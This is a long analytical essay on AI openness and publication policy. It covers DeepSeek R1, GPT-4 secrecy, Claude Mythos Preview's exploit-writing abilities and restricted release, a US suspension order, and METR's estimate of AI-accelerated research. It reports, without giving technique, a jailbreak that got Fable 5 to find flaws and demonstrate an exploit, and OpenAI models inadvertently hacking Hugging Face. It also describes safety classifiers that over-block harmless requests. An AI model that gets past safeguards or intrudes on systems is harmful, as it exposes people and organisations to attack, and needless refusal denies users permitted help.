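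R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added details about safety and the kinds of data it had used. In the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the reviewer Subbarao Kambhampati said the company had "basically showed its hand". *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a researcher in AI governance, questioned the R1 paper's claims about innovation and cost as well as the review itself, and asked for compulsory documentation of data and independent audits.

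### How quickly others caught up

R1's method spread within months. By September 2025 people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested the method was sound. Huan Sun of Ohio State University thought R1 might have had some influence on almost all of that year's research into training language models by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method DeepSeek used.

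Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they have reproduced GPT-4's method, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed it. Its rivals could still build better models. GPT-4 was rated 392 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, which put it below the 5th percentile of competitors. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download 22 months later, was rated 2,029 and beat about 96% of them. The two companies may have run the test differently, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. OpenAI's secrecy may have slowed its rivals, but nobody can know by how much without seeing what they would have done with the method.

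Selling access to a model can also reveal some of what its developer wanted to withhold. In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the *Nature* reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. But it acknowledged that its earlier model had learned from web pages, and that some of these contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Some of GPT-4's ability may therefore have reached competitors without anyone deliberately copying it.

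R1 also stayed useful as newer models appeared. Eight months after R1's release, Sun told Scientific American that it was still very competitive for researchers. When Sun's team compared models on scientific tasks such as analysing and visualising data, R1 was not the most accurate, but it was among the best at balancing ability with cost. An open-weight model can therefore be useful to criminals as well as researchers without being the best available.

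### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness helps explain why these two decisions are hard to rank. He separates the control problem, which is how to make an advanced AI system do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever holds such a system uses it for the common good. Publishing a method can make the control problem worse while easing part of the political problem.

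| Open about | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | More people share control and benefits | Developers race more closely |
| Safety methods | Outsiders can improve them and use them | Other secrets may slip out |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may speed up |
| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust one another | Few, in Bostrom's view |

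A close race makes AI systems harder to control because no developer can risk falling behind. Bostrom imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could use the safe system until it found something better, but one with equally capable rivals would fall behind if it did. He also doubts that many competing AI systems would restrain one another, since developers who share code may build the same flaw into all of them.

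Openness makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits for itself. But governments, large companies and rich people would still have an advantage, because computing power matters more once algorithms are free, and they can buy the most of it. Bostrom points out that some people might prefer this to control by whichever laboratory makes a breakthrough. His overall judgement also depends on whose interests count. Faster progress is a large benefit to people alive now, who might otherwise die before advanced AI arrives, but someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about the added risk of catastrophe.

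By these standards, OpenAI's choice looks better than its critics acknowledged. The company told the public what GPT-4 could do and where it might be dangerous, and held back the science and code. DeepSeek published the science and the weights, the disclosures that do the most to make a race closer. But Bostrom also thought early openness does little harm, because the information will have spread anyway by the time AI becomes truly dangerous. Someone who thought in 2023 that such AI was decades away could accept his whole argument and still want GPT-4's method published.

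Bostrom noticed that a company's openness doesn't guarantee it will share its most powerful systems if it can stop publishing at will. This is a flaw in any plan to get the benefits of both publishing and withholding by publishing early and stopping later. OpenAI's history supports his point. Co-founder Elon Musk had argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been "flat out" wrong to share its research so openly. Boucher, a blogger, took this as an argument against letting a for-profit company control the technology at all. DeepSeek is also free to withhold its next model, though it cannot take back R1.

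### Policies at other laboratories

MIRI had gone further toward secrecy in 2018 than either company, although it had no product to protect. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", staying inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to the debate over openness.

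MIRI was trying to understand the foundations of reliable AI, and it could not predict what else its ideas might lead to. Some might be safe to publish, like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and does nothing to make computers faster. Others might resemble probability theory, which isn't needed to run an image classifier but was central to the invention of machine learning. Because the consequences might take five or ten years to appear, MIRI preferred to wait before publishing. Its researchers also said they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to judge each idea's dangers before mentioning it. MIRI expected that keeping its research private would mean fewer recruits, donations and collaborators, and less criticism from outside.

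Anthropic has competitors, but it gave a similar reason. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published a week before GPT-4 appeared, said that the company generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up progress. Anthropic continued to publish methods for making models more honest and less harmful, some of them commercially valuable. It also said that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and begun to release Claude only once publicly available models had come closer to it in capability.

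Google DeepMind's chief executive and its scientists emphasised different reasons for publishing less. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, notes that the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested to *Time* that the industry might need to stop publishing openly, and compared careless developers to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

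In ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the scientists also say that managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others, including papers with sensitive details of Google's Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. One scientist called a ban on publishing a "career killer", and for some it was a reason to leave. DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

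### Telling safety from commercial advantage

Withholding a method has the same effect on rivals whatever the reason, but knowing the motive helps outsiders predict what a company will do when safety and profit conflict. OpenAI began selling GPT-4 on the same day it withheld the method. That timing doesn't reveal its motive, because a company mainly interested in keeping its lead would do the same, and so would one that sincerely believed the product was safe to sell but the method was unsafe to publish.

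Sutskever's interviews are the best evidence about OpenAI's decision. He told Kahn that the secrecy was mainly due to competition, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. Six weeks later, in the talk *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (Stanford eCorner, 2023), he again said that models were not yet capable enough for safety to drive the decision. He was less clear with The Verge, calling both reasons "self evident" in an interview quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Is Everything It Promised Not to Be*. His remarks about competition deserve the most weight, since a company gains little by admitting to the less flattering motive. They also suggest that the OpenAI Charter's forecast that safety concerns would reduce publication had not yet come true in the way its readers might have expected.

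Most companies are less candid, so outsiders need evidence that is more likely under one motive than the other. They should therefore look at what a company does with bad news about itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worried about misuse and a company worried about competitors would each withhold a powerful new method 90% of the time. Withholding the method then wouldn't help outsiders tell the two motives apart. Now suppose that the first company would publish an embarrassing safety test result 60% of the time, and the second only 20%. Publishing the result would triple the odds in favour of the safety motive, and suppressing it would halve them.

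Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back research in which Google's models did poorly. Withholding such research does nothing to keep a dangerous method from criminals. DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Safety could justify that until OpenAI had fixed them, but according to ITdaily, DeepMind withheld the work to avoid seeming hostile. This evidence comes from a few scientists, most of them unnamed, and concerns particular papers, so it can't show that every restriction was commercial.

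A company can also show that it is serious by giving something up. Anthropic gave up possible income and publicity when it kept Claude off the market in 2022. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that this restraint did not last. It says Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, then released models such as Claude 3 Opus that the company described as doing so, without clearly acknowledging a change. If the post is right, Anthropic may still have meant what it said in 2022 and later changed its mind, but the change would be a reason not to treat an early sacrifice as a promise.

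Confidential disclosure can also test whether a developer is withholding its method for safety. A developer that fears misuse can explain the method to a regulator or an auditor who does not compete with it. Refusing to do so makes the safety explanation less convincing, although the developer may fear leaks. OpenAI's plan to consult third parties about GPT-4 could have supplied such evidence, but only if the public learned whom it consulted and whether it ever took advice that hurt its business. Anthropic's redacted reports on research acceleration raised the same difficulty in 2026.

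Wasil and colleagues propose that laboratories set up boards of safety and security staff to review risky publications, and have researchers answer a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each decision. Laboratories would store withheld findings in a private archive with a dated record, so they could release them later or share them with people who need them. The dates could also protect researchers' credit for a discovery, as Breit had planned to do for American physicists in 1940. An outside inspector could compare the reasons written down at the time with what the laboratory later did. But the board's members would still work for the laboratory, so the record would be of little use unless outsiders could read it.

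### The case for publishing anyway

Supporters of open models think outsiders should not have to rely on a company's motive, since they can rarely establish what it is. Sutskever himself stated their main argument at Stanford, which is that open models prevent power from concentrating among the people who build AI. Nobody can switch off a copy of R1 that someone has already downloaded, whereas the owner of a closed model decides who may use it, and a government can overrule the owner. Sherwood News reports that in 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its Claude models for everyone after the American government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals.

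Openness also lets people check what companies say. Tunstall argued that it is very hard to evaluate whether AI systems are risky unless their developers share much of their process. Outside scrutiny may be especially useful for safety work because, as Bostrom notes, a developer soon finds out if its model is less capable than it hoped, but can believe for a long time that an unsafe model is safe. Secrecy is also hard to justify if it delays well-funded rivals by only a few months but shuts out universities and small companies for much longer. Closed laboratories depend on earlier openness too, since GPT-4 is based on the Transformer, which Google researchers invented and published.

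These are good arguments for publishing R1's method. They are weaker for publishing its weights, because a developer can release withheld weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. DeepSeek warned that attackers could trick R1 into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning could make such plans more workable. Further training could also remove its safeguards. DeepSeek judged R1's built-in safety to be moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much better when combined with a separate risk control system. But people who run the weights on their own machines can leave that system out.

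Sutskever thought open release would become irresponsible at some level of ability, and gave the example of an AI system that could set up and run a biological laboratory by itself. Many supporters of openness could accept such a limit in principle, but would reasonably object to letting OpenAI decide when a model had reached it, since OpenAI profits from keeping models closed. DeepSeek has an interest too, because publishing attracts users, investors and talented researchers. An outside body could test models before their weights were released, and let developers publish any that add little to what criminals can already do. That would address these conflicts of interest better than trusting either kind of company, but it would work only if the body also had authority over developers in other countries.

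## Claude Mythos Preview and limited release, 2026

In 2023 Sutskever said that publishing a model's weights would become irresponsible at some level of ability. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious flaws in software and write exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to offer to ordinary paying customers, even without giving them the weights. It published an account of the model's abilities but let only selected organisations use it, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It wanted them to repair important software before other developers had similar models.

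### What the model could do

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this work, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. In one test, they asked models to write exploits for Firefox flaws that a later version had already fixed. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and have a working one by morning. The oldest flaw it had found was 27 years old, in an operating system known for its security.

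Outside tests mostly showed that the model was a real advance. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen sets of test results and called the model a major advance in writing exploits.

The model found one minor security flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded in a post excerpted on bubbles.town that the excitement had been "primarily marketing". He was judging how well the model finds flaws in one program, while Epoch AI's conclusion was about how well it exploits them, so both could be right.

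### Who was admitted

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

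Starting with large suppliers made sense because when Microsoft or Apple repairs an operating system, it protects everyone who installs the update, and a small group is less likely to leak access. But within weeks Anthropic was investigating a leak. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online forum had gained access.

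On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also says hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. After the expansion, Glasswing reached only about 200 organisations. In October Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access, and security professionals could apply to join.

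### Hashes and deadlines

At the time of the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues described a few repaired flaws in detail and discussed others without naming the software. Readers could not check the claims about unnamed software, so the team published a hash of each withheld document. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash, but changing even one letter of the file changes the hash. When Anthropic eventually publishes a document, anyone can calculate its hash and confirm that the company has not rewritten it, but until then the hash is not evidence that the document's claims are true.

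Anthropic later set up a public ledger of these hashes. Each entry starts with only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity after reporting it, and the software's name when the period for confidential repair ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the ledger, so the company cannot quietly erase a mistake. By 2 November the ledger held 7,349 entries, according to Anthropic.

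The ledger works only if the company reveals the details on time. In June the security firm VulnCheck complained that the ledger had hardly changed in nearly three weeks, and that ten findings had passed their 90-day deadline without appearing. By November Anthropic's site listed dozens of flaws by name.

For flaws reported in 2026, Anthropic follows the software industry's usual version of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, publishing after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter deadlines for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. The company will aim to disclose serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or as soon as a patch is out. It may allow 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.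 Anthropic will generally withhold full technical details until 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

### More flaws than maintainers could patch

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

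Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 6,202 flaws in them that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62.4% of those checked, were as serious as the model had estimated. If the same proportion held for the rest, about 3,870 of the reported flaws would be that serious.

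By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The company acknowledged that finding flaws no longer limited progress, because checking, reporting and patching them took much longer. Its figures for 2 November, which include minor flaws and those found by other Claude models, show how the number falls at each stage.

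| Stage | Open-source findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside firms' check, so some may be false alarms. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. Others had asked Anthropic to slow down because they were already flooded with poor AI-written bug reports. Many maintainers are volunteers. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Customers used a public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

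The shorter deadlines for 2027 could make this problem worse. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so a maintainer working on one at a time could repair only about two within 30 days. Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. That protects the maintainer but leaves the unreported flaws in the software, where somebody else may find them.

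### The dispute over the list

In 2012 the bird flu papers appeared in full partly because nobody had managed to draw up a list of approved readers. Anthropic could quickly draw up a list of who would get access to Claude Mythos Preview because it owned the model and did not need other countries to agree, but those it left out had no say.

European authorities were among the first to object. In April heise online's *Anthropic* relayed a Politico report that the company had largely excluded European security agencies. Banks had a similar complaint, because JPMorganChase had been a partner from the start and other American banks had since joined. On 16 April an Anthropic executive promised British financial institutions access within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Ten days later, British and European banks were still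 waiting while Anthropic checked that it could provide access securely, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2026). The Next Web reported that Germany's central bank had urged the European Union to demand access, because European banks could not realistically test their defences without it.

Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, warned in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power". LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that by 11 May OpenAI was discussing giving the Commission access to its own new cybersecurity model. Three weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency would join Glasswing. The June expansion included organisations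 in France, Germany, India, Japan and other countries friendly to the United States, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

The American government also wanted some influence over the list, although it was in a legal fight with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to give the military unconditional use of its software. Government agencies still wanted Mythos, and The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the National Security Agency had it by the end of April. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, the White House objected on security grounds. Officials also feared that the company lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own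 work. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). By then the government was using the model itself and had an interest in who else received it, so it was poorly placed to judge the list neutrally.

Open-source maintainers had been promised better treatment. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argues that the best security tools must not go only to organisations with money and staff. But Stenberg signed a contract for access and waited weeks. Eventually, someone else with access scanned curl and sent him a report. The blogger at anderegg.ca (2026) thought this "wild" for such an important project.

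Some of these complaints are stronger than others. A bank that runs purchased software benefits from the supplier's patches even without access to the model. It has a better case for access to test systems it wrote itself, and a project like curl has a better case still, since its repairs protect many others. But Anthropic also had commercial relationships with some of the companies it admitted. In April it suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over this kind of work. Such a body could decide who gets access with less suspicion of favouritism, much as IBBIS does for the protein-design data.

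### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that no developer it knew of, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities generally. It now said that Fable's safeguards blocked those abilities. The company had doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch and tested them for thousands of hours with American and British officials and other outsiders.

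Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Other Claude models stayed available.

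Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and demonstrate an exploit for one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, says that older and weaker models, some from competitors, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

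The two sides settled the matter within three weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused more harmless requests. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after what Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, describes as a Commerce Department review of national security concerns. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

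Anthropic is an interested party, but its account is the most detailed available. If its tests were accurate, the order did little to keep dangerous abilities from foreigners, who could get the same help elsewhere. The order also cut off foreign defenders and, because of the way Anthropic had to comply, American ones. The government may have wanted to act before it knew how far the jailbreak went. That would be a reasonable motive for a short pause, but it is a weaker reason for an order based on nationality, since an American criminal could misuse the model just as easily.

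Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. An agreed scale could help officials decide when to intervene, though the companies drafting it make the products that officials might withdraw.

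Europeans saw the episode as confirming the fears raised in April. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes that defenders outside the United States need alternatives because Washington can restrict critical technology on its own.

### Fable, Mythos and Astra

In April, Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public, including abilities unrelated to security. After splitting it into two versions, Anthropic let the public use the model from June but blocked certain requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, so that a slightly successful jailbreak would unlock something harmless before anything dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers instead.

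This safety margin annoyed customers, and Anthropic later reduced it. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, the company said that updated versions would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions. Axios noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. Better classifiers or commercial pressure could explain the change, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more from the number of interruptions alone. They would also need to know how many dangerous requests got through before and after. Anthropic kept the division when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and let organisations in biomedical research as well as cybersecurity apply for Mythos.

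OpenAI took a similar approach. It said its Astra model had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. It planned to release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, and it warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Both companies were now asking customers to accept some mistaken refusals in exchange for early access to a strong model, and were vetting those who wanted fewer restrictions.

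### Warning defenders or alerting rivals

Anthropic could have told its partners privately and announced nothing. By publishing, it created what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because competitors learned that such a model was possible, and an attention hazard, because criminals learned where to look.

Competitors caught up quickly. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. AISI had reported in the spring that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks. On 1 December, less than eight months after the April announcement, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that OpenAI's models had broken into a much harder simulated network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. The German Marshall Fund thought Chinese models were unlikely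 to match Mythos 5 soon, but cited reports that they could already do most of what Fable 5 did.

This speed is weak evidence that the announcement helped rivals. If Mythos Preview's skills came from general progress in coding and reasoning, companies pursuing that progress would have acquired them anyway. OpenAI was offering Europe a cybersecurity model five weeks after the announcement, and had probably done most of the work on it before the announcement. The news may still have persuaded rivals to put more effort into these skills, but outsiders would need to see how the companies' plans changed after April to establish that.

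The announcement helped attackers less than the model would have, but they could act on the news without Mythos. Anthropic wrote in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, so a criminal who read about Mythos could try one of those. In the summer, hackers attacked American water systems with a script that AI had apparently written, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, although nothing connects the attack to the April announcement.

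Defenders outside Glasswing had the most to gain from publicity, since they would have learned nothing from a private programme. Some acted on it. Anthropic says that many organisations began checking their own code with public models, and the European Central Bank asked lenders how they were preparing. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) reports that on 22 June an alliance of American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand intelligence agencies warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". For these defenders the case for publishing is fairly strong, because rivals were likely to build similar models whether or not Anthropic publicised its own.

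In August Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations repeated the warning in an open letter. The previous month, OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked the company Hugging Face. The signatories described a "defenders' window" for repairing old weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*. They asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous flaws, governments to pay for defence and share intelligence, and frontier developers to give defenders their best models during major incidents, along with money and training. Without that help, a small water company might have nobody to install the patches. Axios pointed out that the signatories did not commit to any deadlines or spending.

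## Anthropic's reports on AI speeding up AI research, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic described what Claude Mythos Preview could do to other people's software. In June it began publishing figures on how much its Claude models were helping to build their successors. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

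### The figures of June 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code. Company leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they were counting scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only code that went into production. The 80% figure is probably too low, because Anthropic cannot trace everything Claude wrote.

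In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa of METR considered what the figure would imply if other work were a strict bottleneck, with every task needing coding and other work in fixed proportions. If an engineer used to spend half the day coding, output could only double even if coding took no time. On these assumptions, an eightfold rise means that either Claude sped up the other work too or much of the extra code was worth little. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

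Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what would follow if staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed. The author thought this very unlikely, but if convinced of it, would have shortened their median forecast for fully automated coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

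Some of the other figures came from tests. In one, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the test does not show that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

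Claude was less impressive at deciding what to try next. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, and asked its models to suggest a better step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's own choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

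These figures cover separate parts of the work, and speeding up some parts may not speed up the whole as much. Anthropic had already found that Claude produced code faster than people could review it. Outsiders still did not know how much faster the company's models were improving.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on this subject. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly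 speed up research before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

METR had much more access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

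Anthropic also showed METR the scores of unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The dates matter because a model can help with research long before the public hears of it. METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR was getting "employee-like access", but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

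### An estimate of about two

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a result that is easy to grade, such as code that must pass a set of tests. The estimate is based partly on an index that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI. The index combines many tests into one score, so researchers can follow progress over several years even as models master the older tests.

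| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about how hard the tests are. Changing those assumptions produces the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other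 companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

The later pace may also look faster because Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025. The scores of newer unreleased models, however, made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. The estimate also covers only work that is easy to grade, and it is unclear whether the models are improving as quickly at open-ended work.

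METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It thought other non-AI causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress was twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

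### How much faster the researchers must be working

To double the pace of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than two times. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple model to estimate the difference between the speedup of researchers and the speedup of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

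In the model, progress comes from more computing power for training and better methods for using it. If each used to supply half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2. If methods used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

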